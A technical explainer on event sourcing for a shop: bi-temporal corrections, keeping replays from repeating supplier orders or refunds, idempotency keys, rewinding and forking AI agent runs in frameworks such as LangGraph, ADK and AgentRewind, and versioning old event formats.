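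Both figures are available if each event has an effective date, also called a valid date, and a recording date, as in the investment-fund system. *Rails Event Store*, a software library, keeps them in fields called `valid_at` and `timestamp`, according to Arkency's *Fixing the past and dealing with the future using bi-temporal EventSourcing*. "Bi-temporal" is the usual term for records with both dates. A query then specifies two times:

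state(t, r) = the fold of all events valid by time t and recorded by time r, leaving out those rejected by time r

Suppose events 1 to 4 happen on Monday and events 5 and 6 on Tuesday, and the manager rejects event 3 on Thursday. The rejection's valid date is Monday, and its recording date is Thursday.

| Stock at close of business | As known that evening | As known on Thursday evening |
|---|---|---|
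| Monday | 10 | 70 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 62 |

An auditor asking why the shop ordered more goods on Monday needs the figure of 10, while an analyst working out how much stock the shop normally holds needs the 70. The shop can still reproduce exactly a report it printed on Monday evening, because a query with Monday as its recording time ignores Thursday's rejection.

The fold has to apply events in order of their valid dates. In the forum thread *Changing something in the past ;-S*, an investment fund gets one name in January 2016 and another in January 2017. In June 2017, someone adds a change to a third name, backdated to before January 2017. If the software applies the events in the order it recorded them, the third name wrongly replaces the January 2017 name.

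In *Eventual Business Consistency*, Beck gives the example of a customer who says that last year's change of address was wrong and that the move was two years ago. The company has to undo two years of processing and redo it with the right address. Beck expects that, without both dates, staff will enter the differences in an account for manual corrections and hope that they cause no trouble later.

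The company may already have acted on the old figures, for example by paying wages. TigerBeetle's *One for the Treble, Two for the Time* (2026) recommends comparing what the company believed at the time with what it knows now, and recording the difference as an adjustment. In its example, a firm holds 25 shares for a customer and learns on Wednesday that each share became four on Monday. The customer should have had 100 shares since Monday, so the firm records an adjustment of 75. It also has to correct any calculations that used the old quantity and price.

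The shop can do the same for a month whose accounts it has closed. It replays the log without the mistake to get the right figure, then records the difference as a compensating event in the current month, so the closed accounts stay as the shop reported them.

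## Preventing repeated external effects during replay

The shop replays its log whenever it rebuilds the stock table or makes a retroactive correction. If the code that processes event 4 contacts the supplier, and the connection is live during replay, each replay sends the supplier another order for 90 units.

A replay that uses only *apply* methods doesn't repeat external effects. They can repeat when the replay runs code that does more, as in Fowler's 2005 design, where processing an event can include calls to other companies. In a newer system, a program that places supplier orders can place them again if it subscribes to the event store and a developer resets it to the beginning of the log.

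### Silencing the gateway

Fowler's *Event Sourcing* recommends sending all outside calls through a gateway, a component that can withhold them. In its example, a shipping program must notify customs each time a ship enters a port. The event processor turns a flag on before it handles a new event and off afterwards. The code for a port calls the gateway on every arrival, even during a replay, but the gateway sends the notice only if the flag is on. Developers therefore don't have to add a replay check to every business rule.

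If a shop stays open during a replay, the replay needs its own gateway, or at least its own flag. With a shared flag, processing a customer's order could turn the flag on and let replayed messages out, or the replay could keep it off and block a real order to the supplier. The flag doesn't block calls to the supplier that bypass the gateway, but running the replay under an account without the supplier's password does.

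Suppose the shop adds a rule to email customers whose orders it declines, then replays last year's events with the new code. If the gateway is live, every customer whose order was declined last year would get an email. Fowler would normally keep the gateway off here, and write special handling for the first replay if the shop wants to notify people about past events.

Storing decisions as events, as Verraes advises, also prevents errors about past effects when a rule changes. Suppose a shop gives a free hat with every 1,000th teddy bear, and later with every 750th. If it applied the new rule to its past purchases, the shop would conclude that the 750th buyer got a hat and the 1,000th did not, when the opposite happened. The shop can avoid this by storing each award as an event, or by logging when each version of the rule took effect and recalculating with the version in force at the time.

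### Saving the answers to outside questions

During a replay, a program can skip sending messages that need no answer, but some code needs information from an outside system. In another of Fowler's shipping examples, the program looks up the value of a cargo when the ship enters port on 3 November. A replay on 5 December has to use the 3 November value, even if the value has since changed.

Some outside systems can report what a value was on a given date. For those that can't, the gateway can save each answer and return it during replay. Fowler's code finds the saved answer by the event being processed, the type of query and the cargo's registration code. If it finds none, it queries the pricing service again. That is right for a new event, but during replay it would silently put today's price into an old calculation. A gateway in replay mode should instead stop with an error if it finds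 no saved answer.

The shop has to keep these answers as long as it keeps the events, because it cannot rebuild the state without them. For values that rarely change, Fowler suggests saving only the changes.

Some calls both change something and return information. An order to the supplier might return a delivery date. During replay, the gateway must not send the order again, but the code that follows still needs the date. The gateway has to save the supplier's reply with the order and return it when the replay reaches the same point. If the software crashed before saving the reply, the shop doesn't know whether the order went through, as with the refunds described earlier, and someone has to ask the supplier.

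### Sending messages later

Fowler points out that if an outside system needs a notice only at the end of the month, the program can reprocess events freely until then. The gateway can hold each message until its release date, or a separate event can trigger the sending.

The shop could send its supplier orders at six each evening. If the manager found the mistaken write-off at four, the shop could drop the order for 90 units without having to cancel it with the supplier. At six, the program should check whether the corrected stock level still requires an order. Waiting would delay goods the shop does need, and it would not help with order C, because a customer at the checkout expects an immediate answer.

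### Idempotency keys and their expiry

An idempotency key lets the receiver recognise a repeated request:

1. The shop creates a key for the supplier order and saves it before making the call.
2. The supplier's system places the order and stores the key with the result.
3. If a request with the same key arrives again, the supplier's system returns the stored result and does not place another order.

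Li's simulated billing service, which is modeled on the payment company Stripe, returns an error when a request reuses a key with different details, so the key can also be used to detect a request that has changed since the first attempt.

When Li made every operation that needs a key accept one, agents attached keys in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. When software attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs finished the task without duplicating anything. The keys worked even when the original request was still on its way, a case where checking fails. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The duplicates came from 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, of which 68% duplicated the action, and from two retries for which the agent had made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

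Keys work only if the receiver supports them. In Li's ordinary set-up, only two of the 11 kinds of operation that needed keys supported them. Receivers also don't keep keys forever. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business tools that agents can call, stores them for 24 hours by default.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) also assumes 24 hours. It considers a retry justified only if the original key still protects the same request, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. Adding a key at the second attempt does not help, because the receiver cannot connect it with the first attempt.

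The expiry of idempotency keys matters more for replay than for ordinary retries. If the supplier keeps keys for 24 hours, the shop can safely repeat a call after ten minutes, but if the shop replays event 4 through a live gateway a week later, the supplier will send another 90 units even though the key is the same. A replay may process events that are years old, so idempotency keys cannot replace a silent gateway.

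### Choosing the key

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content of the request and a time period. If the agent rewords a note to the supplier, or the retry falls just inside the next time period, the retry gets a new key, which doesn't protect against repeating the action.

*Agent-First Tool API* has developers choose which fields of a request go into the key, so they can leave out the note. But if they leave out too much, and the key depends only on the item and the quantity, a second order for 90 units on the same day looks like a repeat. The shop receives the first order's confirmation again, and the supplier doesn't send the second 90 units.

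The shop can avoid both problems by deriving the key from the event that records the intention to order. Every attempt at that order then has the same key, while a new order has its own event and therefore a different key.

Software should attach the key, because models can choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave three models a timed-out request, its valid key and sometimes a useless extra key. When the prompt called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 attempts, used the wrong key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the extra key an "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 attempts. The other two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, always chose correctly. A gateway that attaches the key doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. The test covered only four simulated software tasks.

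### Correcting messages that have already gone out

All of these methods prevent a repeat of event 4. A retroactive correction needs more, because the supplier still holds an order that the shop should never have sent. *Retroactive Event* deals with this by comparing two lists of messages:

1. The gateway keeps a list of every message it has sent since the branch point.
2. The shop recalculates the history without event 3. The gateway sends nothing, but it makes a second list of the messages it would have sent.
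3. The software removes every message that appears in both lists.
4. Messages left in the first list should not have gone out, so the shop cancels them. Messages left in the second list are missing, so the shop sends them.

For the supplier, the first list contains an order for 90 units and the second is empty, because the reorder rule would not have run without the write-off. The shop therefore has to cancel the order. If 55 of the 60 units had really been broken, the stock would have fallen to 15, the rule would still have ordered 90, and the shop would not have to contact the supplier.

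The shop has to re-execute its decisions in the second step. If it only replayed the recorded events, event 4 would put the order in both lists, and comparing them would reveal nothing to correct.

When the software compares messages, it should ignore details that change on every run, such as timestamps. If the corrected history contains two identical notices and only one went out, Fowler's sample code treats both as matched and never sends the second. Also comparing the command behind each message would tell the two notices apart. The gateway has to log the cancellation too, or after another correction to the same period it would find the original order again and send a second cancellation.

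The same program can compare actual and intended events for every outside system, but developers have to write the corrections separately for each one. In Fowler's example, the system sends customs a cancellation or a new notice, and he admits that real agencies may be less accommodating. Some corrections need a person, who at least gets a list of what happened and what should have happened.

Order C is one of those. If the shop emails its customers, the first list has a refusal and the second has a confirmation for 25 units. Sending the confirmation automatically would promise goods the shop has not reserved, so an employee should call the customer instead.

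Fowler suggests the same comparison after a bug fix. The system reruns the original events with the corrected code, and the two lists show which messages the bug changed.

### The output commit problem

Researchers working on crash recovery dealt with irreversible messages long before event sourcing had its name. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer, which cannot undo printing a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out. Before a system sends a message to the outside world, it must be able to recover the state from which it sends that message, whatever fails afterwards. This is the output commit problem, which the survey credits to a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini.

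If the shop ordered 90 units and then lost event 3 in a power cut, the recovered log would show 70 units in stock, and nobody could tell from it why the supplier had an order. The simplest solution is to save every input before anyone outside the program can see its effects, but then the program has to wait for the disk each time.

Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes a way to reduce the waiting. Programs inside the system may act on each other's messages before the system saves them to disk, because it can roll those programs back. Each message carries a record of the earlier messages it depends on. The system holds any message to the outside world, even an acknowledgement to a device, until it has saved everything on that record.

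Solving the output commit problem guarantees only that a recovered log can account for the shop's order. The order would still be wrong even if event 3 were safely on disk before the order went out. To catch the mistake, the shop would have to hold the order until someone had checked the write-off.

Recovery by replay also requires a program to do the same thing again when it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs in the same order. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a slightly weaker requirement, under which a program may be unpredictable at certain points, such as when a message arrives, as long as the system can identify each of those points and log enough to reproduce it.

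### Durable execution engines

Durable execution engines, such as Temporal and Microsoft's Azure Durable Functions, use this kind of replay to run business processes that must survive crashes. A developer writes the process as an ordinary program, called a workflow, and puts outside calls into separate steps. The engine saves each step's result. After a crash, it reruns the workflow from the beginning but returns the saved results for finished steps.

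Suppose a workflow checks the stock, orders from the supplier and then emails the manager, and the machine crashes just before the email. On the second run, the engine returns the saved stock figure and order confirmation instead of repeating those steps, so the supplier receives only one order. The workflow then sends the email.

Reusing saved results during replay works only if the code between the steps is deterministic. For example, a workflow might check the computer's clock and order from one supplier before noon and another afterwards. If the original run checks the clock at 11:59 and the replay checks it at 12:01, the replay will try to place an order that has no saved result. Developers therefore have to obtain times, random numbers and outside data in a way that lets the engine save the values and return them during replay.

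A crash can still leave a step's outcome unknown. If the machine crashes before the engine records the supplier's confirmation, the engine runs the step again, so the step still needs an idempotency key.

### When a restored agent writes a different request

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) points out that durable execution and idempotency keys both assume a restarted program will make the same request again, which language models often don't do. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, small rounding differences in the graphics processors can change its text. Saving the model's replies along with the other results avoids this during an exact replay, but not when someone restores an agent to an earlier point to try again.

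Suppose the shop's agent refunds 40 dollars to a customer, and the operator then restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the refund. The agent now has no memory of the payment. It reads the same complaint, decides on the same refund and generates a new reference number. If the payment company uses that number as the idempotency key, it treats the request as new and refunds another 40 dollars.

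In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, all 10 runs that restored an agent from a checkpoint duplicated the action, and none of the 10 runs without a restoration did. The experiment was small and used simulated services, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues also examined 12 agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. They counted at least 45 reported issues with the side effects of tool calls across the 12, from one each in OpenHands and Vercel AI to eight or more in LangGraph. These counts are weak evidence of which framework is safest, since popular frameworks attract more reports.

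Their proposed defence, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restoration, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers, and look at those that express the intention, such as the amount and the recipient. One of two things would then happen:

- *Replay.* If the new call means the same as the old one, the agent gets the recorded response and nothing goes out. This would apply to the second refund of 40 dollars.
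- *Fork.* If the new call means something else, such as a refund to another customer, the software blocks it and shows the earlier record. The call can go ahead only as part of an explicitly new branch of the run.

Zheng and colleagues did not evaluate this defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misclassify a call. If it classifies a repeat as a new action, the software blocks the call and someone has to review it. Classifying a genuine second refund as a repeat is worse, because the agent receives a confirmation for money that was never sent. The software should therefore block any call whose classification is uncertain.

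*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that lets an agent return to a checkpoint during a long task. The system restores everything before the checkpoint from the log instead of generating it again, so external effects from that part of the run do not recur. But it can reverse only changes to files in the agent's workspace. If the agent made the refund after the checkpoint, the customer keeps the money, and the agent may decide to pay it again. The agent does receive a summary of the abandoned attempt, but it writes that summary itself, mainly to record what it has learned about the task, and might not mention the refund.

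The shop's domain log is a more reliable record because it keeps the refund events when someone restores the agent. Before calling the payment company, the gateway can search the log for a refund for the same complaint. If it finds one for the same amount and customer, it can return the recorded result, whatever reference number the agent has made up. If the amount is different, an employee has to decide whether the shop owes the customer a second payment.

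## Rewinding and forking an agent's own run

Many agent frameworks let an operator restore an agent to a checkpoint, as in the refund example, and some call this time travel. The operator either returns the agent's conversation and working state to an earlier record in the run log or starts a new branch from that record. Some frameworks also restore files, but the shop's domain log does not change.

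Suppose the shop's agent opens the damage report, wrongly concludes that 60 units are broken, and writes them off. The operator has three options:

- *Resuming* continues the run from its last record, usually after a crash.
- *Rewinding* returns the run to an earlier record, such as the one just after the agent opened the report, and continues from there.
- *Forking* copies the run up to that record and continues the copy as a separate run. The original stays available.

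### What current frameworks restore

Developers build a LangGraph agent from steps called nodes, and the software saves checkpoints between them. LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes a "replay" operation that starts from a chosen checkpoint, reusing the saved results of earlier nodes but re-executing the later ones, including their model calls and requests to outside services. If the operator replays the shop's run from just before the write-off, the agent may send the same command again. The shop would reject it, but only because fewer than 60 units are left.

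Forking a run in LangGraph means changing its saved state at a checkpoint and continuing from there. In LangChain's example, one node picks socks in the dryer as a topic, and the next writes a joke about it. Changing the topic to chickens at the checkpoint between them reruns only the second node and leaves the original history intact. According to LangChain, resuming from a past checkpoint on LangSmith's Agent Server always creates a fork.

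If the original run paused for a person's input after the checkpoint, the new branch pauses for input again. This makes sense for approvals, because the person approved the original request and the agent may write a different one this time.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has separate functions for rewinding and resuming. ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents* gives the example of a user who makes requests A, B and C. Rewinding to before B restores the session's state and saved files to their condition after A. Requests B and C remain in the log for debugging, but ADK leaves them out of later prompts.

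The rewind does not restore data that belongs to the user or the whole application rather than to the session. If the shop's agent had saved a user-level note that scratched boxes mean total loss, the note would survive the rewind and could cause the same mistake again. The rewind is not a single transaction, so the documentation advises against rewinding a session that is still active.

When ADK resumes a run, it reuses the results of tools that finished and reruns the one that did not. ADK's *Resume stopped agents* warns that a tool may run more than once and tells developers to add their own duplicate check to tools that make purchases.

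*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* also describes how its toolkit resumes a conversation. The toolkit keeps settings and status in one file and each event in its own file. To resume, it loads the settings, replays the events to rebuild the conversation, and continues from the last event the agent processed. If the conversation gets too long for the model, the toolkit puts a summary of older messages in the prompt but keeps the full messages in the log.

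The developers timed event saving and recovery on 433 coding conversations with 39,870 events. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds, and recovering the longest conversation, which had 358 events, took 32.1 milliseconds. A model call typically takes between one and 30 seconds. The redesigned OpenHands had 30.0 system failures per 1,000 conversations, compared with 78.0 for the old version. Most of that improvement came from removing network connections between components, so it is weak evidence of the event log's effect on reliability.

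### Restoring files along with the conversation

To rewind a session, *L3M* appends a record that marks the later messages as retracted, and the next fold over the log leaves them out. If record 7 retracts record 6, the model no longer receives record 6, but an investigator can still read it in the log. A fork creates a new agent with the conversation up to the chosen point and permissions no wider than the original agent's.

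L3M also restores files:

1. Before a file tool writes, the software saves the file's old contents in Git's storage.
2. At the end of each turn, it combines that turn's saves into one commit and notes where the agent's Git branches stood.
3. When someone rewinds to an earlier turn, it restores every file that the agent's file tools have changed since, and resets the branches.

The developers proved that a restored file matches the one the agent replaced, assuming Git returns what it stored. Git eventually deletes old saves, so the guarantee is temporary. It does not cover commands that have already run or anything that has left the computer, such as a web request or code pushed to another server.

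L3M may still let an agent push code without asking if a person approved the destination in advance. An operator therefore cannot assume that a rewind can reverse an action just because the action needed no approval.

The table also includes AgentRewind, the checkpoint system mentioned earlier.

| System and operation | Conversation and working state | Files |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands SDK, resume | rebuilt from the log | left as they are |
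| LangGraph, replay or fork | taken from the checkpoint | only data held in the checkpoint |
| ADK, rewind | restored for the session | the session's saved files |
| ActiveGraph, replay or fork | rebuilt from the log | only data held in the log |
| L3M, rewind | recomputed from the log | changes by its file tools, and Git branches |
| AgentRewind, rewind | restored from the log | most files in the workspace |

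None of these operations restores running processes or reverses changes at outside services. Zhuang and colleagues mention separate tools for processes, such as CRIU and DeltaBox. CRIU saves and restores a running program, while DeltaBox saves and restores both the files and the processes in an agent's isolated environment.

### ActiveGraph's determinism contract

ActiveGraph, the system that rebuilds a run without new model calls, organises an agent as a set of *behaviours*. A behaviour is a piece of code that reacts to certain events, may call a model or a tool, and appends further events. The current state is a graph of objects, such as documents and claims, which the software computes from the log. For this to give the same result every time, Nakajima sets a determinism contract for the code in a behaviour:

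- It must not read the clock, generate random numbers or create random identifiers directly. It gets times from the recorded events and identifiers from ActiveGraph.
- It must not read or write anything outside the system except through ActiveGraph's own model and tool functions.
- It must not depend on shared data that can change between one run of the behaviour and the next.

Because a model's replies vary, a behaviour that calls a model cannot meet the contract the first time it runs. Like a durable execution engine, ActiveGraph saves the response and reuses it during replay. It looks up each response by a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole request, including the messages, the model's name, the available tools and the required output format. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.

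Such keys are not enough when an agent repeats a call. The shop's agent might check the stock before and after the write-off and get 70, then 10. Both calls have the same name and arguments, so a replay also has to return the saved answers in their original order.

ActiveGraph has two replay modes. In *permissive* mode, the default, it reads the events from the log and uses saved responses wherever the request matches. If a developer has edited a prompt, the request's hash no longer matches, and ActiveGraph makes a new model call. The new reply could lead to a new tool call, such as an order for 80 units where the log has one for 90. The gateway should therefore stay off here too if someone only wants to inspect a past run.

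In *strict* mode, the behaviours run again with the saved responses, and ActiveGraph compares each event they produce with the recorded one. It stops at the first difference and reports the event. Nothing checks the contract in advance, so developers discover violations through strict replay. For example, a behaviour that reads the clock passes in permissive mode but fails in strict mode.

Stately Agent, a toolkit for building agents as state machines, saves only inputs from outside the machine, such as messages and model results, and stores a hash of the resulting state with each one. During replay, it calls no models and runs no actions, and it raises an error if a recomputed state's hash differs from the stored one. Stately's *The event log* states that matching hashes do not prove that the log is complete. For example, if the last entry is missing, the earlier hashes still match.

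Nakajima's 671-event demonstration tests reproducibility. It runs offline on prerecorded model and tool responses in less than 30 seconds, and two runs produce byte-identical logs. The log also links each claim in the final memos to the document, evidence and model call behind it. Because the responses never vary, the identical logs show only that ActiveGraph's own code behaves the same way each time. The demonstration does not test whether a live agent would reach the same conclusions twice or do better research, and Nakajima does not claim that ActiveGraph improves task results.

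### Comparing a fork with the original run

Forking saves money when someone wants to test a change late in a long run. Nakajima gives the example of a 200-step run in which an operator changes one setting at step 150. The fork copies the earlier events and reuses their saved responses, so the first 149 steps cost nothing, and new model calls begin at step 150. ActiveGraph can then list the objects and links that differ between the two runs. The copied events keep their original identifiers, so anyone can check that the runs share a beginning.

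To test a clearer prompt, the shop's operator could fork the run just after the agent opened the damage report, add an instruction to distinguish scratched boxes from broken goods, and see whether the agent still writes off 60 units. One fork is weak evidence, though, because the model might have read the report correctly the second time even with the old prompt. Several forks with each prompt would give a better comparison.

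The fork also needs an environment that matches its conversation, which dates from when the shop had 70 units. A live stock query would now return 2. Folding events 1 and 2 from the domain log into a test copy of the shop gives the forked agent the same 70 units that the original agent saw, and any write-off in the copy leaves the real stock unchanged.

### Whether rewinding helps an agent finish its task

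AgentRewind, from August 2026, lets the agent decide when to go back. The process has four steps:

1. The software saves the conversation and a snapshot of the workspace each time the model makes a decision.
2. An agent that is stuck asks for a list of earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
3. The agent chooses one and writes a note about what it has learned.
4. The software restores the conversation and files, adds the notes from all abandoned attempts, and lets the agent continue.

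Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. After each submission, a test program reported only the first requirement the agent had failed. A run ended in failure if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row.

| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
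| Start over with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety check before each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, restarting alone achieved more than half of the improvement. AgentRewind's advantage over restarting was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for the smaller model.

One assignment shows the advantage of rewinding. The agent had to repair a software library and build a catalogue of image files without changing six deliberately damaged test files. The catalogue program, run with the wrong setting, overwrote the test files. An agent that continued from there created new damaged files that did not match the originals. Starting over restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. AgentRewind returned to the point just before the catalogue program ran,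 kept the repairs, and completed the task.

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than not rewinding. When Zhuang and colleagues disabled file restoration, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% when it never rewound. The restored conversation described files that had since changed. The shop's agent would be in a similar position if the operator rewound it to a time when the stock was 70 while the real figure stayed at 2.

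These results probably overstate the benefit for ordinary work, because many of the assignments involve operations that destroy data, although each can also be solved without rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, AgentRewind raised the success rate by less, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Starting over lowered it to 70.8%.

The agents also had a test program that reliably reported failures. In the shop, the mistaken write-off looks like a success, so the agent would have no reason to rewind. Even with reliable feedback, an agent given another chance at 50 failed runs completed only 30% with rewinding and 8% without.

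### Deciding when and how far to rewind

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, September 2026), a separate reviewer, which uses the same language model as the agent, decides whether the agent should go back. It examines the run whenever the agent asks to go back, and otherwise every four to eight steps. It can refuse a request if, for example, an action failed because the agent skipped a preparatory step, since the agent can usually just do that step.

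If the reviewer approves, the software chooses the checkpoint in two stages. It first finds the part of the run that probably contains the cause of the failure. Within that part, it looks for the latest checkpoint from which the agent would no longer face the same obstacle, to keep as much good work as possible.

The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks, which cover simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments, and questions that require web searches and files. Its average success rates with three models were 47.0%, 69.4% and 76.5%, which were 3.1, 6.6 and 3.0 percentage points higher than those of the best competing method for each model.

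The method came first in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the ninth, Qwen3.8-27B answered 50.7% of the web and file questions with this method and 52.6% with one that restarts with written reflections. Yu and colleagues partly attribute this to the 24-step limit, which left little time to benefit from a rollback. The competing method also had two attempts of up to 24 steps each, which may have helped it.

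They also tested the two halves of the method separately on the science experiments:

| Version | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without recovery | 67.9% | 31.4% |
| Keep the lessons, do not roll back | 70.5% | 34.0% |
| Roll back, do not give the agent the lessons | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| Do both | 76.8% | 36.7% |

With DeepSeek-V3, the combination clearly beat either method alone. With the weaker Qwen3-14B, it beat rolling back alone by only 1.3 points, about three or four of the 271 tasks.

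In the two simulated environments, the software often restored a checkpoint by resetting the simulation and repeating the agent's earlier actions. Repeating actions is harmless in a simulation, but with a real agent it would repeat external effects.

### What the agent should remember

An agent that forgets an abandoned attempt may repeat it. Without the notes, AgentRewind's success rate with GPT-5.4 fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, below the 62.2% for agents that never rewound.

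An agent that remembers everything after a rewind may act on facts that are no longer true. Yu and colleagues therefore keep only four kinds of information: the task's objective, knowledge about how the environment works, milestones from earlier attempts, and the reason the last attempt failed. They leave out descriptions of the current state, which the agent must get from the restored checkpoint.

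Their instructions also require each note about a failure to state the conditions under which it happened. If a note said only that "the write-off tool does not work", the shop's agent might never use the tool again, so the note should say that the tool rejected 80 units because only 70 were available. The instructions also forbid sweeping conclusions, such as that a task is impossible or that the agent has checked every option.

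These rules suit a rollback that restores everything the agent has changed. Outside effects survive it, and neither group measured how often agents forget them. If the operator rewinds the shop's agent to just after it opened the damage report, the notes should treat the following facts differently:

| From the abandoned attempt | What the notes should do with it |
|---|---|
| The report describes scratched boxes, not broken goods | keep it, because the report has not changed |
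| The agent saved a draft reply in its workspace | keep it only as history, if the rewind removed the draft |
| The shop has 10 units | drop it and have the agent check the stock again |
| The write-off triggered an order for 90 units | keep it, because the supplier still has the order |

The agent should not be the only source for the last of these facts, because its run log does not contain the supplier order. Before the agent continues, the software can search the domain log for events from the abandoned run and the later events they triggered, and add them to the notes. In the shop, the search would find the write-off and the supplier order. The manager can then reverse the write-off and ask the supplier to cancel the order before the agent reads the damage report again.

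## Keeping old events readable when formats and code change

The manager can reverse the agent's write-off only if the shop's current software reads event 3 correctly. Developers change software often but rarely delete events. *Schema Evolution for Event Sourced Actors*, from the documentation for the open-source programming toolkit Apache Pekko, points out that new code therefore has to keep working with events in old formats.

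### A correct log that gives a wrong stock figure

In the first version of StockWrittenOff, a field called *quantity* counts single units. Suppose the shop starts handling goods in cases of 12, and the developers release a second version in which *quantity* counts cases. The new fold multiplies the field by 12, so at event 3 it subtracts 720 units instead of 60. The stock falls from 70 to −650, and order B then lowers it to −658.

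Nobody has altered the log. The product page keeps showing 2, which the old code computed, until someone rebuilds the table. But the shop also replays the stream to check each new command, so it would start refusing every order. The error would be harder to spot with a write-off of a single unit, because removing 12 units instead of one might still leave a plausible figure.

Appending a compensating event while the code is wrong causes a second error. The new code reads event 3 as a write-off of 60 cases, so the system would accept a reversal of 60 cases. That adds 720 units and brings the stock from −658 to 62, which happens to be right. When the developers fix the code, event 3 removes only 60 units again, but the reversal still adds 720, so the stock jumps to 722. The developers should fix the code before anyone corrects the stock.

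Young (2017), in *Versioning in an Event Sourced System*, gives the example of a thermostat that logs 27, 27, 27, 80.6 and 80.6 degrees. Nobody can tell from the numbers whether the room became very hot or the thermostat switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Young's rule is never to change what an existing field means. The shop's developers should have given the count of cases a new field name.

### Writing an upcaster

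Upcasting converts an old event to the current format when the system reads it. Seven damaged units are not a whole number of cases, so the shop's developers go back to counting single units. They introduce a third version with a field called *units*, and write this conversion:

```
upcast(event):
    if event.type is not StockWrittenOff: return event
    version 1: return version 3 with units = quantity
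    version 2: return version 3 with units = quantity × 12
    version 3: return event
    any other version: stop with an error
```

The fold now subtracts *units* and needs no rule for cases. Event 3 still has a quantity of 60 in the store, but every program receives it as 60 units. The loss report and the ReverseWriteOff command have to use the same upcaster, or they will repeat the mistake. The conversion factor of 12 is correct only if every case held 12 units, because the second version doesn't record case size.

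The upcaster also depends on version numbers. If the developers changed the meaning of *quantity* without changing the version number, old and new events look identical. Their dates might distinguish them, unless old and new software ran side by side during the release. A build identifier on each event, like the one in Dudycz's hotel example, would show which software wrote it.

According to Young, developers must be able to convert any old version of an event to the new one. If they can't, they have a new kind of event and should give it its own name.

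### What developers use in practice

Most of the evidence on this comes from one interview study. Overeem, Spoor and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical characterization of event sourced systems and their schema evolution*, interviewed 25 engineers in 22 sessions and examined 19 systems in detail. The event stores ranged from 50,000 events to more than a billion. The engineers had used five techniques, often several in the same system:

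| Technique | Engineers | Main cost | Audit value | Undoing old actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant reading | 11 | developers cannot rename fields | originals stay | works, but a default value can hide missing data |
| Several versions side by side | 2 | every program needs rules for every version | originals stay | works if the undo code covers every version |
| Upcasting | 12 | reading slows down as conversions pile up | originals stay | works while developers keep the conversions |
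| Converting in place | 5 | a faulty script can destroy data | originals are lost without a backup | depends on what the conversion kept |
| Copying to a new stream | 14 | time, storage and a switchover | originals stay if the old stream does | works if references between events survive |

The counts show what these engineers had tried but don't measure what works best. The engineers were volunteers, 16 of them had three years' experience or less, and Overeem and colleagues do not claim to have interviewed enough people to hear every view. Two of the researchers also develop a large event-sourced product.

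The engineers named five main difficulties: changing event formats, learning to think in events, immature tools, slow rebuilding of projections, and privacy law. One said the team had "dreaded the upgrading". Eight of the 19 systems never changed a stored event. Three changed events at set times but kept backups permanently, and the other eight changed events without keeping every backup. In this last group, the original event may be missing when someone tries to undo an old action.

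Overeem and colleagues advise starting with tolerant reading and side-by-side versions because these techniques are the simplest. They recommend adding upcasting when those are no longer enough, and copying streams only when speed or maintenance suffers. They reserve in-place conversion for systems that don't need an audit log. A team that expects to undo agents' actions has reason to start upcasting earlier, because it makes each conversion explicit.

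Later research adds little. The engineers interviewed for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) did not bring up how event messages change over time, and the paper notes that the messaging protocols have no built-in versioning. *Uncovering the Hidden Potential of Event-Driven Architecture* (2023), a research agenda, mainly summarises the 2021 findings on this point.

### How the techniques fail

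A tolerant reader matches fields by name, ignores any it doesn't recognise and fills in a default for any that are missing. If the developers had renamed *quantity* to *cases*, the reader would find no *cases* in event 3 and might use 0. That write-off and every genuine one from the same period would then subtract nothing from the stock, leaving the shop to sell broken goods. Young recommends making a field compulsory if the event makes no sense without it, so that its absence causes an error.

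Tolerant reading can also lose data when a program saves an event again, because the program drops the fields it ignored. A program that copies the shop's log this way could erase the run identifiers that the manager needs to find an agent's other changes.

When several versions of the software run side by side, servers on the old version cannot always read new events. Some developers therefore write each event twice, once in each format. This can work for messages, but Young advises against it in event sourcing because events are replayed. A fold that accepts both formats would subtract the same write-off twice, and one that accepts only the new format would skip events from before the change, which exist only in the old format.

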